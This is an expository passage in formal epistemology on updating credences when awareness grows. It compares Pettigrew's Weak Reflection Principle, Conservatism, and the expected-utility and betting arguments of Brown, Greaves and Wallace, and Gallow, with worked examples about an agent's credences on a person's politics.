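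Pettigrew proves a similar result about accuracy. He assumes that the measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper, continuous and additive. Additive means that the inaccuracy of a set of credences is the sum of the inaccuracies of its members. If an agent's prior violates the principle, some alternative prior, together with an alternative to each possible posterior, would make her more accurate in total whatever the truth turned out to be. There are no such alternatives if her prior satisfies the principle.

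Suppose her credence in X is 0.5 now and will be either 0.6 or 0.8 later. She could instead have a credence of 0.55 now, and later have 0.55 where she would have had 0.6, or 0.75 where she would have had 0.8. The table gives the total Brier penalty for the earlier and later credences.

| Credence in X, now and later | Penalty if X is true | Penalty if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.6 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
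| Alternative: 0.55, then 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.5, then 0.8 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| Alternative: 0.55, then 0.75 | 0.265 | 0.865 |

### Plans for hypotheses nobody has thought of

Both arguments assume that the agent has an updating plan. Someone waiting for a test result can decide in advance what to believe given each possible result. But nobody can decide in advance how to respond to the idea of a leftist, because anyone who considers the question already has the idea. An agent can expect that something new will occur to her, and a separate principle, Awareness Reflection, is meant for agents who anticipate awareness growth. She still can't plan for a specific hypothesis she has not conceived.

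Pettigrew suggests two ways of understanding the agent's plan, one of which is as a disposition to change her credences in a certain way if a certain idea occurs to her. People have many dispositions to respond to things they have never thought about. This fits well with Mahtani's view that a guest can have dispositional attitudes towards a second tenant she has never thought about.

If plans are dispositions, there is a fact about which posteriors the agent might adopt, even though she cannot list them. The principle can then apply to her, but the sure-loss argument for it becomes less convincing. The bookmaker in such an argument usually needs to know only what the agent knows. To be certain of his £1 in the example above, he would have to know how she will respond to ideas she has never had, and losing money to someone who knows more than she does is no sign that she is irrational.

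A defender can reply that the bets only illustrate a conflict between the agent's prior and her dispositions that exists whether or not anyone can profit from it. The accuracy argument, which involves no bookmaker, supports this reply. But the agent cannot discover the conflict by thinking about her own credences, so the principle is more like a description of a well-designed agent than a rule she could try to follow.

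Pettigrew instead uses the plan to judge the change that the agent actually made. On this reading, the agent never needs to have had a plan, even as a disposition. Her new credences are rational if they could have come from some plan that it would have been rational for her to adopt, had she been able to. This removes the need to explain what goes on in her mind beforehand, but whoever is judging her is free to invent the rest of the plan.

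### Why Pettigrew calls the principle toothless

When an agent is about to receive evidence, the Weak Reflection Principle constrains her a great deal. Suppose her credences in "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" are again 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. She is about to learn whether Jan is a conservative, and she will become certain of whatever she learns. Let r be her posterior if Jan is a conservative, s her posterior if not, and λ the weight on r. Then

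c(conservative) = λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 0 = 7/12,

so λ must be 7/12. Since r gives "liberal" a credence of 0, the principle also requires that

c(liberal) = 7/12 × 0 + 5/12 × s(liberal) = 3/12,

and so s(liberal) must be 3/5. This is the answer that conditionalization gives. Pettigrew shows that the same reasoning works in general. If the agent will become certain of exactly one of several incompatible propositions, the weight on each posterior must equal her prior credence in the corresponding proposition, and the posteriors must come from conditionalization.

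Awareness growth does not determine the weights, because thinking of a new distinction does not make the agent certain of anything on her old agenda that she doubted before. In Pettigrew's example, the agent has credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. It might occur to her that the left divides into socialists and communists, in which case she will give 3/12 to "socialist", 2/12 to "communist" and 7/12 to "right". Or it might occur to her that the right divides into social and fiscal conservatives, in which case she will give 7/12 to "left", 2/12 to "social conservative" and 3/12 to "fiscal conservative".

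| | Jan is on the left | Jan is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After dividing the left | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| After dividing the right | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Average of the two posteriors | 1/2 | 1/2 |

She satisfies the principle, with a weight of 1/2 on each posterior. But noticing that there are two ways to be on the left gives her no reason to become less confident that Jan is on the left. Pettigrew calls the principle "slightly toothless" because it allows one bizarre response as long as another balances it. The principle would also allow much larger changes, such as a plan to move to 1/100 after one discovery and to 99/100 after the other.

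If the plan is only a device for judging what she did, the balancing response can be pure invention. Let r be the posterior she actually adopted. To show that her change satisfied the principle, choose a small weight λ for r and give the remaining weight to an invented posterior q, where

q(X) = (c(X) − λr(X)) / (1 − λ).

*Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) uses a version of this formula in a proof. The weight λ must be small enough that q gives no possibility a negative credence.

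The agent's prior credences in "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" are 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. When she thinks of the distinction between classical liberals and ordoliberals, she becomes three times as confident that Jan is a liberal, and her credences become 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12. With λ = 1/4, the formula gives an invented posterior of 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12. Her prior is exactly a quarter of her actual posterior plus three quarters of the invented one. Anyone defending her can therefore claim that she would have adopted the invented credences if some other idea had occurred to her. The claim need not be true, because on this reading she did not have to have the plan.

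There is one exception. Suppose the agent was certain that Jan was not a liberal, but gives "liberal" a credence of 1/12 after her awareness grows. For the average to equal her prior,

λ × 1/12 + (1 − λ) × q(liberal) = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both must be 0, which means λ must be 0. If her posterior has any weight, no invented posterior can balance it. Piermont's extended Bayesianism places the same limit on discoveries that resemble paradigm shifts.

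Even this exception does not contradict Pettigrew's claim that any posterior can be balanced, because his definition allows weights of zero. Someone defending the agent can invent a plan in which a different discovery would have left her prior unchanged, and give that outcome all the weight, so that her actual posterior does not affect the average. This satisfies the principle as Pettigrew defines it, but does not justify her change of mind.

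Huttegger's work suggests a reason to value the principle despite its weakness. He extends a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to prove that an agent's possible changes of credence can all be represented as conditionalization in some richer space of propositions if and only if her prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. The richer space may include propositions she could not express. He argues that if no such representation exists, she cannot have changed her credences by learning something, so the change is irrational, at least to a first approximation.

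This is a good reason to apply the principle to evidence that an agent cannot put into words, but a weaker reason to apply it to awareness growth, where by assumption she has learned nothing about the world. Huttegger also presents the principle only as a necessary condition of rational learning. The propositions in the richer space might be mathematical artefacts unconnected to any real evidence, as the invented posterior above illustrates.

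### When only one discovery is possible

Pettigrew's objection assumes that the agent's awareness might grow in more than one way. If there is only one possible posterior, its weight must be 1, and the principle reduces to

c(X) = r1(X) for every X on the old agenda.

This is Conservatism. It follows immediately from the definition, although Pettigrew does not draw this conclusion in his paper on awareness growth. The conclusion is awkward for him because he thinks an agent can reasonably raise her credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2 when she realises that there are two kinds of liberal. If that were the only thing that could occur to her, a bookmaker could buy a £12 bet on "liberal" from her for £4 and sell it back to her for £6.

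Pettigrew's earlier paper considers a case with a single possible posterior, though not one in which awareness grows. The agent's evidence permits two different sets of credences. She has one in the evening, when she is stressed, and knows she will have the other after a night's sleep. She breaks the principle, yet each set is rational on its own. Pettigrew has no clear intuition about whether they are irrational together, and he leaves the reader to decide whether the case refutes the principle.

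The same question is more pressing for awareness growth. Under the principle, whether an agent may change her mind about Jan when she notices that there are two kinds of liberal depends on how she would have responded to some other idea that never occurred to her. It is hard to see why that should matter.

An agent's awareness might also not grow at all. If her plan includes this possibility and she would keep her prior in that case, she satisfies the principle whatever she would do in the other cases, because she can put a weight of 1 on keeping her prior and 0 on everything else. The bookmaker can then no longer be sure of a profit, because she might buy the bet back at the price he paid. So the principle constrains her dispositions only if some discovery is bound to happen, or if there is a reason to exclude the possibility that nothing new occurs to her.

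### When the discovery is a new rival

Expansion creates a further problem, which also follows from the definition. Suppose the agent is certain that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and let T be the proposition that one of these is true. Her prior in T is 1, so the principle requires that

λ1r1(T) + λ2r2(T) + … + λnrn(T) = 1.

No posterior can give T more than 1, so the average can equal 1 only if every posterior with a positive weight gives T exactly 1. A posterior that gives "leftist" any credence gives T less than 1, so its weight must be zero. This is another form of the exception described above, because the agent had credence 0 that Jan was none of the three. Under Pettigrew's principle, the exception applies whenever an agent discovers a credible rival to a list it was certain was complete.

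If every posterior in her plan gives some credence to a new rival, no weights will make those posteriors average to her prior, and she faces a sure loss. Suppose each possible discovery would leave her with credence 3/4 or less in T. A bookmaker can sell her a £12 bet on T for £12 now and buy it back for £9 later. She loses £3 even if Jan turns out to be a leftist, because she has already sold the bet. But if even one possible discovery, or discovering nothing, would leave her prior unchanged, she satisfies the principle and may give new rivals as much credence as she likes in every other case.

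Neither of Pettigrew's papers discusses this consequence. Romanovskiy comes close to it when he notes that old credences summing to 1 leave no credence for a new hypothesis. The result about weights goes further, because it applies even if the agent is willing to lower her old credences.

A natural remedy is Pettigrew's Strong General Reflection Principle, which requires every weight to be positive so that no possible posterior can drop out of the average. He offers an argument from bets for it but says that there is no corresponding argument from accuracy dominance. The bets also don't guarantee a loss. In the example, the agent could buy the bet on T for £12, then sell it for £12 if she had kept her prior and for £9 if she had thought of a rival. She might lose money and could not gain any. The argument has to include trades on which she expects only to break even, because if she expected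 a profit from every trade, her average winnings would be positive and she would have to gain in some case.

Positive weights would also make the principle far too strict for expansion. If the agent had been certain that her list was complete, every posterior would have to give T a credence of 1, so she could never give any credence to a new rival, whatever she discovered.

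## Do the expected-utility arguments require an agent to keep its old credences?

The Weak Reflection Principle hardly restricts what an agent may believe after a discovery. Arguments from expected value could restrict it more, because they use her prior to rank the credences she might adopt and require her to adopt the best. But when she merely thinks of something new, some of these arguments give no recommendation and others require her to keep every old credence.

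### Brown's argument for planning to conditionalize

Peter M. Brown published the oldest of these arguments in 1976. His agent knows that exactly one of several propositions is true and that she will soon learn which. She will then choose the action with the highest expected utility according to her credences at that time. She must now choose an updating plan.

A possible world, in Pettigrew's presentation of the argument, assigns "true" or "false" to every proposition on her agenda. A world therefore settles what she will learn. Together with her plan, it also settles which posterior she will adopt and which action she will choose. So the utility of a plan r at a world w is simply the utility, at w, of the action that r leads her to choose there. Call this u(r, w). The plan's expected utility according to her prior c is

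Exp(r) = the sum, over all worlds w, of c(w) × u(r, w).

Brown shows that no plan has a higher expected utility than a plan to conditionalize, whatever decision the agent will face. Also, for any plan that departs from conditionalization, there is some decision for which that plan has a lower expected utility than conditionalizing.

Suppose the agent's credences in "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" are 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12, and she is about to learn whether Jan is a conservative. Afterwards a bookmaker will offer her, for £6.60, a bet that pays £12 if Jan is a liberal. If she learns that Jan is not a conservative and conditionalizes, her credence in "liberal" will be 3/5. She will value the bet at £7.20 and buy it. If she instead plans to move to 1/2, she will value it at £6 and decline. Under either plan she will decline if Jan turns out to be a conservative. By her prior, the expected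 utility of planning to conditionalize is

3/12 × £5.40 − 2/12 × £6.60 = £0.25,

and the expected utility of the other plan is zero.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives a short proof of the first part of Brown's result. Let E be one of the propositions the agent might learn. If she conditionalizes on E, she chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to c(w)/c(E), her prior rescaled to the worlds where E is true. Multiplying by c(E) doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so no other choice does better over those worlds according to the prior itself. Adding this up over all the propositions she might learn gives the result.

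This shows only what she should plan to do. To conclude that she should actually conditionalize when the evidence arrives, Pettigrew adds a principle that the philosopher Sarah Paul calls Diachronic Continence. Under this principle, an agent who intends to do something if E happens, and who gains no reason to abandon that intention, must do it when E happens. Paul is sceptical of the principle.

### Why the calculation fails when awareness grows

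Brown's calculation requires each world to determine the agent's posterior, but her worlds usually don't determine it when her awareness grows. Under the odd plan discussed earlier, which satisfied the Weak Reflection Principle, the agent's credence that Jan is on the left falls from 1/2 to 5/12 if she divides the left, and rises to 7/12 if she divides the right. A bookmaker will then offer her, for £6.50, a bet that pays £12 if Jan is on the left. She will buy it if she has divided the right, because she will value it at £7, and decline it if she has divided the left, because she will value it at £5.

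If Jan is on the left, this plan will earn her either £5.50 or nothing, depending on which idea occurs to her. But the world in which Jan is on the left doesn't specify which idea that is, since she has no opinions about ideas she has not had. The plan therefore has no definite utility at that world, and so no expected utility. Pettigrew concludes that if Brown's argument establishes anything about awareness growth, it establishes Anything Goes. This is weak support for Anything Goes, because some other argument might still constrain her even if nobody can calculate the plan's expected utility.

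Brown's calculation still works if only one discovery is possible and it is a refinement. The world and the plan then determine how the agent will bet on the old propositions, and keeping the old credences has the highest expected utility by her prior. As with the Weak Reflection Principle, the result depends on how many different discoveries she might make.

*Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace 2006) adapts Brown's proof from thirty years earlier, replacing the utility of actions with epistemic utility, which need not depend on any decision. The epistemic utility of a plan at a world is that of the posterior it produces there, often measured by accuracy. The adapted proof needs one extra assumption. In Brown's proof, the agent's action has the highest expected utility according to her posterior because that is how she chooses it. But her posterior might not have the highest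 expected epistemic utility according to itself. Greaves and Wallace therefore assume a strictly proper measure of epistemic utility, which guarantees that it does. The rest of the proof is almost unchanged.

The Brier score illustrates this for "liberal". Calculated with the agent's prior, the expected penalty is 3/12 × 0.16 + 2/12 × 0.36 = 0.100 if the agent plans to conditionalize. It is 0.104 if the agent plans to move to 1/2 on learning that Jan is not a conservative, and to 0 otherwise. It is about 0.188 if the agent plans to ignore the evidence and stay at 1/4.

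Applied to awareness growth, the argument fails at the same point as Brown's. If Jan is on the left, the odd plan's penalty for "left" is 0.174 when the agent has divided the right and 0.340 when she has divided the left, so the state of the world does not determine which penalty to use.

### Calculating the expectation on the agent's behalf

Alejandro Pérez Carballo urged Pettigrew to consider a repair. The agent has no credences about how her awareness will grow, but somebody else could supply them and calculate the expectation for her. These credences must form a coherent extension of her prior, meaning that they match it wherever she already has a credence, add credences about what she will think of, and obey the probability axioms.

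Pettigrew accepts that Brown's argument supports Conservatism if this is legitimate. He says the agent is then formally like someone who is sure to learn only a tautology, so every coherent extension recommends keeping the prior.

The comparison with a tautology needs a further assumption. Here are two coherent ways to extend the credence of 1/2 that Jan is on the left. Both give equal credence to the two possible discoveries.

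| | Left, and she divides the left | Left, and she divides the right | Right, and she divides the left | Right, and she divides the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery unrelated to Jan's politics | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Discovery related to Jan's politics | 5/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 5/24 |

An agent that keeps its credence of 1/2 always declines the £6.50 bet, so its expected utility is zero on both rows. The odd plan is to buy the bet only after dividing the right. Its expected utility is 1/4 × £5.50 − 1/4 × £6.50 on the first row, a loss of 25p, and 7/24 × £5.50 − 5/24 × £6.50 on the second, a gain of 25p. So keeping the old credence does better under one coherent extension, and the odd plan does better under another.

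The same construction works for every plan that satisfies the Weak Reflection Principle. We use the weights λi that produce the prior as credences in the possible discoveries, and set the credence in "X is true and the agent makes discovery i" to λi multiplied by the posterior ri(X). Under this extension, following the plan is conditionalizing on the discovery she makes. If every coherent extension is acceptable and a plan may respond differently to different discoveries, the repair supports the Weak Reflection Principle and nothing stronger.

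To reach Conservatism, a defender must also assume that thinking of an idea is no evidence about the old propositions, which excludes the second row. This assumption is reasonable for an agent who happens to think of a distinction within the left, and it seems to be part of what Pettigrew means by awareness growth without new evidence. It is less reasonable for Piermont's patient, whose new awareness was some evidence.

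Pettigrew objects to the repair on different grounds. He asks why only extensions of the agent's prior should count as acceptable viewpoints for judging her new credences. The question at issue is which viewpoints she should accept once she has to assign credences to new propositions, so admitting only extensions of her prior begs the question in favour of Conservatism.

For example, an agent might give credence 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative, then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. An evaluator who extends her prior will expect her to do best with a credence of 1/3 in "liberal", while one who gives each of the four positions 1/4 will expect her to do best with 1/2. Each evaluator recommends the credence in "liberal" that he started with, so someone who doubts that the old credences still matter has no reason to accept the first evaluator's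 answer.

But if the objection works against an argument about plans, it seems to work against Brown's too. Brown also judges plans from the agent's prior, and which plan is best depends on that prior. Anyone who accepts this for evidence needs to explain why it is unacceptable here. One difference is that the agent's prior already covers everything she might learn, but somebody has to add to it before it covers what she might think of. That is a reason to doubt the added credences, but not to replace her credence in "liberal", which is her only opinion on the matter when the evaluator judges the plan.

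So the repair and the assumption about evidence together give some support to Conservatism as a norm for planning how to respond to a refinement. Pettigrew's doubt has more force against the claim that the agent must then carry out her plan. Diachronic Continence requires this only if she has gained no reason to abandon the plan, and the discovery may itself be such a reason.

Question-begging aside, the repair handles expansion badly because every coherent extension keeps the three old credences. This leaves no credence for "leftist", just as treating the discovery as a tautology did.

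### Gallow's direct argument

In another kind of argument, the agent makes no plan. She waits until she has learned something and then uses her prior to choose her posterior. J. Dmitri Gallow prefers this approach in *Learning & Value Change* (2019) because planning to do something is different from being disposed to do it. An addict, for example, may plan to refuse cigarettes and still be disposed to accept them. Gallow argues that someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to follow a plan that no longer has the highest expected value.

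But direct arguments from accuracy have their own problem when the measure is strictly proper. The agent's prior then always gives itself the highest expected accuracy, so she would never change her credences, even after learning something. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew suggested two solutions in 2010. The agent can calculate expected accuracy only over the worlds where the evidence is true, or she can calculate it over all worlds but choose only from credences that give the evidence probability 1.

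Gallow criticises both for relying on a rule about respecting evidence that the pursuit of accuracy does not explain. He also uses an example from the philosopher Ben Levinstein to show that the second can give absurd results with the Brier score. Someone is 60% confident that a prize is behind the left door and 40% confident that it is behind the right. She is also 5% confident that ghosts exist, and considers the two questions unrelated. When she learns that the prize is behind the right door, the rule divides her 60% credence in the left door equally between the two remaining possibilities, ghosts and no ghosts, so her credence in ghosts rises to 32%. If she had distinguished two kinds of ghost beforehand, it would have risen to 42%.

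Conservatism does not guarantee that a new distinction will leave later credences unaffected. Distinguishing two kinds of ghost would not by itself have changed her 5% credence in ghosts, because without evidence the rule leaves every old credence alone. But it would have changed what she believed after opening the door. Under conditionalization, her credence in ghosts stays at 5% throughout, however finely she divides them.

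Gallow's own solution is to let learning change what the agent values. When she learns E, she stops caring how accurate her credences would be if E were false. If V measures the value of credences c at a world w, her new measure is

VE(c, w) = V(c, w) if E is true at w, and a constant if E is false at w.

The worlds where E is false now contribute the same amount to every option, so they cannot affect her choice. For the remaining worlds, the best choice according to her prior is the prior conditional on E. When the agent with credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 learns that Jan is not a conservative, she chooses her credence x in "liberal" to minimise

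3/12 × (1 − x)² + 2/12 × x².

Keeping her old credence of 1/4 gives 0.151. The lowest value is 0.100, at x = 3/5, which is also what conditionalization requires.

### What the prior recommends after a refinement

If the agent learns nothing, Gallow's rule gives her no reason to change what she values, so her measure stays the same and she expects her prior to do best. Gallow makes this point about agents in general, and Pettigrew applies it to awareness growth.

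The agent who gives 1/3 to each of three positions and then divides "liberal" in two has no prior credence in "ordoliberal", so she cannot use her prior to estimate the accuracy of a new credence in that proposition. She can still use it to assess her new credences in the three old propositions, but only if the measure is additive, so that she can score those propositions separately. If she moves to 1/4 for each of the four positions, her prior gives the following expected Brier penalties.

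| | Penalty for keeping 1/3 | New credence | Penalty for moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.222 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| Centrist | 0.222 | 1/4 | 0.229 |
| Conservative | 0.222 | 1/4 | 0.229 |
| Total | 0.667 | | 0.708 |

For "liberal", her expected inaccuracy is 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 0.222 if she stays and 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.250 if she moves. The difference, 0.028, is the square of the distance she moves, so any move increases her expected inaccuracy, as measured by her prior. She must keep 1/3 for "liberal" but may divide it between ordoliberal and classical liberal in any way. This is Conservatism, and Pettigrew thinks it shows that the argument proves too much, because he considers a move to 1/4 each quite reasonable.

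Using this argument to support Conservatism risks circularity. One defence of strictly proper measures, which Gallow traces to Graham Oddie, includes the premise that nobody may change her credences without receiving evidence. Applied to refinement, that premise is Conservatism, so a defender who relied on it to choose her measure would be assuming her conclusion.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* gives a narrower defence, based on one by James Joyce. An agent could learn that any given set of probabilistic credences matches the objective chances, and those credences would then be the only rational ones for her. If some other credences had equal expected value on her measure, it would permit her to adopt them, which would be irrational in her situation. This defence rules out an unprompted change only for an agent who knows the chances, so it does not assume that someone with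 no information about Jan must keep her credence of 1/3. Alan Hájek has objected to Joyce's argument, but it is at least not circular in the way that Oddie's would be here.

The planning and direct arguments also differ in how much they depend on attitudes to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow on agents who follow Lara Buchak's decision theory, which lets them give extra weight to bad outcomes. For these agents, the analogue of Greaves and Wallace's argument supports a rule other than conditionalization. The analogue of Leitgeb and Pettigrew's direct argument, which uses only the worlds where the evidence is true, still supports conditionalization. Conditionalizing without evidence changes nothing, so a risk-averse agent who accepts the direct argument is still bound by Conservatism in refinement.

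### The same argument with money

The pragmatic version of Gallow's argument replaces accuracy with the utility of the action that the agent's posterior leads her to choose. When she learns E, she disregards the utility her action would have if E were false. Judged by her prior, the conditionalized posterior then does at least as well as any other in every decision she might face, and any other posterior does worse in some decision. This version uses no measure of accuracy, so the worry about Oddie's premise does not arise.

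With no new evidence, the posterior that the argument recommends is again the prior. Suppose the agent's credence that Jan is a liberal has moved from 1/3 to 1/2, and someone offers her a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if Jan is a liberal. By her new credence the bet is worth 50p, so she buys it and expects to gain 10p. By her prior it is worth only about 33p, for an expected loss of nearly 7p. The argument relies on the calculation from her prior, so it succeeds only if her prior is still the right standard for evaluating her choices.

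The cost also depends on which bets she meets. At 20p she would buy with either credence, and at 60p she would decline with either. The change in her credence affects whether she buys only if the price is between 33p and 50p. If every price from 0 to £1 were equally likely, the change would cost her about 1.4p on average by her prior. In pounds, that is half the 0.028 difference in expected Brier penalty. The two versions of the argument therefore agree closely, and the Brier score acts like an average over possible bets.

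### Why nothing follows from an expansion

These calculations depend on "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" covering every case. When the agent discovers "leftist", she realises that they don't. Her prior assigns no weight to the world in which Jan is a leftist, so she cannot use it to calculate an expected value for her new credences. Pettigrew concludes that in expansion the direct arguments support nothing stronger than Anything Goes.

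She could give that world a weight of 0, but this would treat her as having been certain that Jan was not a leftist, when she had never considered it. Judged by her prior, the best credence in "leftist" would then be 0 again.

A more promising option is to use the prior only to settle what the agent should believe on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. For example, a bet might pay £12 if Jan is a liberal and return the agent's stake if Jan is a leftist. If her prior in "liberal" was 3/12, she could still regard £3 as the right price, whatever credence she now gives to "leftist". If she uses her prior to price every such bet, her new credences conditional on one of the old possibilities being true must equal her old credences. This is Bradley's Rigid Extension, which allows "leftist" any credence below 1.

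The expected-utility arguments require an agent to keep her old credences only if we add the premise that those credences were opinions about how likely the listed possibilities were relative to one another. The premise is natural for Jan's politics, but the arguments do not supply it, and without it they give the agent no guidance.

### The six arguments compared

The remaining two of the six arguments, both Pettigrew's, support the Weak Reflection Principle. The argument from bets is a variant of one by David Lewis, and the argument from accuracy builds on one that Pettigrew developed with R. A. Briggs. Both rest on the theorems in Pettigrew's earlier paper. Philosophers call these arguments wide-scope because they rule out a combination of prior and plan, which the agent could fix by changing either. The other four are narrow-scope because they take her prior as given and concern what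 she should do with it.

The table shows what each argument supports, according to Pettigrew, when awareness might grow in more than one way. Replacing money with accuracy does not change the result.

| Argument | What it evaluates | Scope | Kind of value | Refinement | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Plan | Narrow | Pragmatic | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
| Greaves and Wallace | Plan | Narrow | Epistemic | Anything Goes | Anything Goes |
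| Lewis, as adapted by Pettigrew | Prior and plan together | Wide | Pragmatic | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Briggs and Pettigrew, as adapted by Pettigrew | Prior and plan together | Wide | Epistemic | Weak Reflection Principle | Weak Reflection Principle |
| Gallow | Posterior | Narrow | Epistemic | Conservatism | Anything Goes |
| Pragmatic twin of Gallow's argument | Posterior | Narrow | Pragmatic | Conservatism | Anything Goes |

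## When may an agent abandon its old credences, and can it be exploited if it does?

Of the six arguments, only Gallow's and its pragmatic counterpart support Conservatism. Both use the agent's prior to decide which new credences are best. Pettigrew argues that they apply to her only while she still accepts her prior as the standpoint for judging new credences, which he calls its normative authority. He thinks that awareness growth removes this authority much more often than evidence does. When her prior loses this authority, she may rationally abandon her old credences, but someone who can predict or cause the change may be able to exploit her.

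### Where a prior gets its authority

If permissivism is true, an agent could have adopted other priors that were also rational given her evidence. According to Pettigrew, her own prior therefore has authority only because it is hers, not because it is more rational than the rest. She "inhabits" these credences, meaning that she sees the world through them, and she must use them in her decisions for as long as she does. But no norm requires her to go on inhabiting them. She may step back and ask whether she still wants to hold them because of illness, grief or a political upheaval, or because she comes to think that she chose her first credences rather arbitrarily. Pettigrew calls such an event a doxastic crisis.

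Pettigrew gives two replies to the objection that evidence should have this effect every time, since learning E shows the agent that her prior was wrong to give E less than 1, and so she shouldn't use it to choose her new credences. First, he says she always knew her prior was flawed in this way, because the ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood, and most of hers were somewhere in between. Second, he says the best explanation of why she should become certain of E at all is Gallow's argument, which uses her prior to evaluate her new credences. An objector who finds it obvious that she should be certain of what she has learned can ignore the second reply, but the first still applies.

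Pettigrew thinks awareness growth is more disruptive than ordinary evidence because it always takes the agent by surprise. Someone waiting for a test result has usually considered each possible result beforehand, but she cannot do this with an idea that has not yet occurred to her. Sceptical hypotheses are his most dramatic example. A person who hears for the first time that the world, including her memories, might have come into existence five minutes ago may briefly stop taking any of her beliefs for granted.

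This shows that discoveries are unforeseen, but not that they are unsettling. For example, learning that some coins have Stonehenge on the back is unforeseen but changes almost none of an agent's beliefs. Much evidence is also unforeseen. The claim about frequency is about human psychology, and Pettigrew supports it with examples rather than data.

Piermont observes that anyone who becomes aware of an event also learns that she used to be unaware of it, which suggests another explanation. The agent learns from any discovery that she set her credences with an incomplete list of possibilities. If this is what undermines her prior, she has a reason to abandon it, and we can ask whether the reason is a good one. On Pettigrew's account that question doesn't arise, because a crisis either happens or it doesn't.

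### Would she have ended up with different credences?

Pettigrew insists that the question of when a prior loses its authority is "a descriptive question, not a normative one". Roughly, he says, an agent's credences tend to lose their authority when she realises that she would now have different ones if she had known of the new possibility at the start of her life as a believer. To apply this test, she imagines the credences she would have started with, conditionalizes them on all the evidence she has received since, and compares the result with her current credences.

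Suppose she began with 1/3 each for liberal, centrist and conservative because she knew nothing about Jan. She then learned that Jan is not a conservative, which left her with 1/2 each for liberal and centrist. Now she discovers that there are two kinds of liberal. Had she known this at the start, she would have given 1/4 to each of four positions. Learning that Jan is not a conservative would then have left her with 1/3 for each of the other three, and so a credence of 2/3 that Jan is a liberal. Her present credence of 1/2 fails the test, so she is free to replace it.

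Another agent might also have a credence of 1/3 that Jan is a liberal, but on the basis of a survey that found that a third of Jan's colleagues are liberals. Knowing about the two kinds would have made no difference to her credence, so it keeps its authority. The test also handles Mahtani's pair of cases, where every formal restriction on Reverse Bayesianism failed. The observer would have given heads a credence of 1/2 however many designs she knew of for the other side of the coin, but the guest would not have given "tenant" 1/2 if she had thought of a second tenant. The test distinguishes these cases because its result depends on why the agent holds her credences.

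But the test depends on what she would have believed, not what she should have believed. An agent who always divides her credence equally among the positions she can name would have given "liberal" 9/11 if she had known of nine kinds of liberal, so the test allows her to move to 9/11. Pettigrew considers the objection that kinds of liberal are mere subcategories. He answers that the ranking of political categories is itself contested, since a movement gains when people treat its position as a major one, so the ranking is no guide to how many people hold each position. That seems right, but the same argument counts equally against treating an agent's ability to name a position as a guide to how common the position is.

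Most crises affect only some of an agent's credences. An agent who has just thought of leftists also has credences about unrelated matters, such as the number of white rhinos left in the wild. She would have had the same credence about rhinos if she had known of leftists all along, so it keeps its authority. Because she also has no new evidence about rhinos, Gallow's argument requires her to keep that credence.

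It is less clear which credences are affected than the rhino example suggests. Suppose the agent thinks that Jan will support a new tax with probability 0.9 if she is a liberal, 0.5 if she is a centrist and 0.1 if she is a conservative. With a credence of 1/3 in each position, the agent's credence that Jan will support the tax is 0.5. If distinguishing two kinds of liberal leads the agent to change its credences in the three positions to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, its credence that she will support the tax rises to 0.6. The agent has thought of nothing new about the tax, but its credence about Jan's support depended on its credences about her politics, so that credence fails the test too.

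### Three bets that can lose and cannot win

So far, the loss of authority has only permitted the agent to change her credences. Pettigrew thinks that in expansion she is sometimes required to change them, and he supports this with a betting argument that goes back to the philosopher Abner Shimony in 1955.

The agent has credence 1/3 in each of the possibilities that Jan is a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and has just realised that Jan might be a leftist. At credence 1/3, she regards £1 as a fair price for a bet that pays £3, so she buys one such bet on each old possibility, spending £3 in total.

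| Jan is a | Winnings | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | £3 | £3 | £0 |
| Centrist | £3 | £3 | £0 |
| Conservative | £3 | £3 | £0 |
| Leftist | £0 | £3 | −£3 |

Before her discovery, she would have expected these bets to break even in every possible case. The bets and her credences have not changed, but she now recognises a case in which she loses £3 and none in which she gains. This is weaker than a sure loss, and Pettigrew calls this kind of argument slightly less compelling. She can still see from it that her old credences are flawed, because they leave no credence for "leftist".

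She can repair the flaw by giving "leftist" any positive credence. With 0.01 for "leftist" and 0.33 for each of the others, she would pay 99p for each bet, or £2.97 in all, and would gain 3p unless Jan is a leftist. The argument doesn't determine how much credence "leftist" must get or which old credences she must lower to make room for it. She could, for example, take it all from "conservative".

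The argument is also limited to agents who accept bets at exactly fair prices. An agent who keeps 1/3 in each old possibility but insists on an expected profit of 1p from each bet would still pay 99p and stand to gain the same 3p. The argument also relies on the principle that anyone who takes a possibility seriously should give it more than zero credence. The probability axioms do not require this, but it is easy to accept for a list of four political positions. The argument does not work for refinement, because the old possibilities still cover every case and the bets still break even.

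### Schipper's agent with more than one prior

Pettigrew's agent has one prior and then, after a crisis, no prior that she has to respect. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025), a preliminary note, describes an agent who never fully trusted her prior. She has several candidate priors and a second-order belief, which assigns each candidate a probability that measures her confidence in it. She uses the most probable candidate. The idea comes from a 2012 model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which an agent dismisses her prior after an event that it made very improbable. In Schipper's version, a new idea is enough for her to dismiss it, even without such an event.

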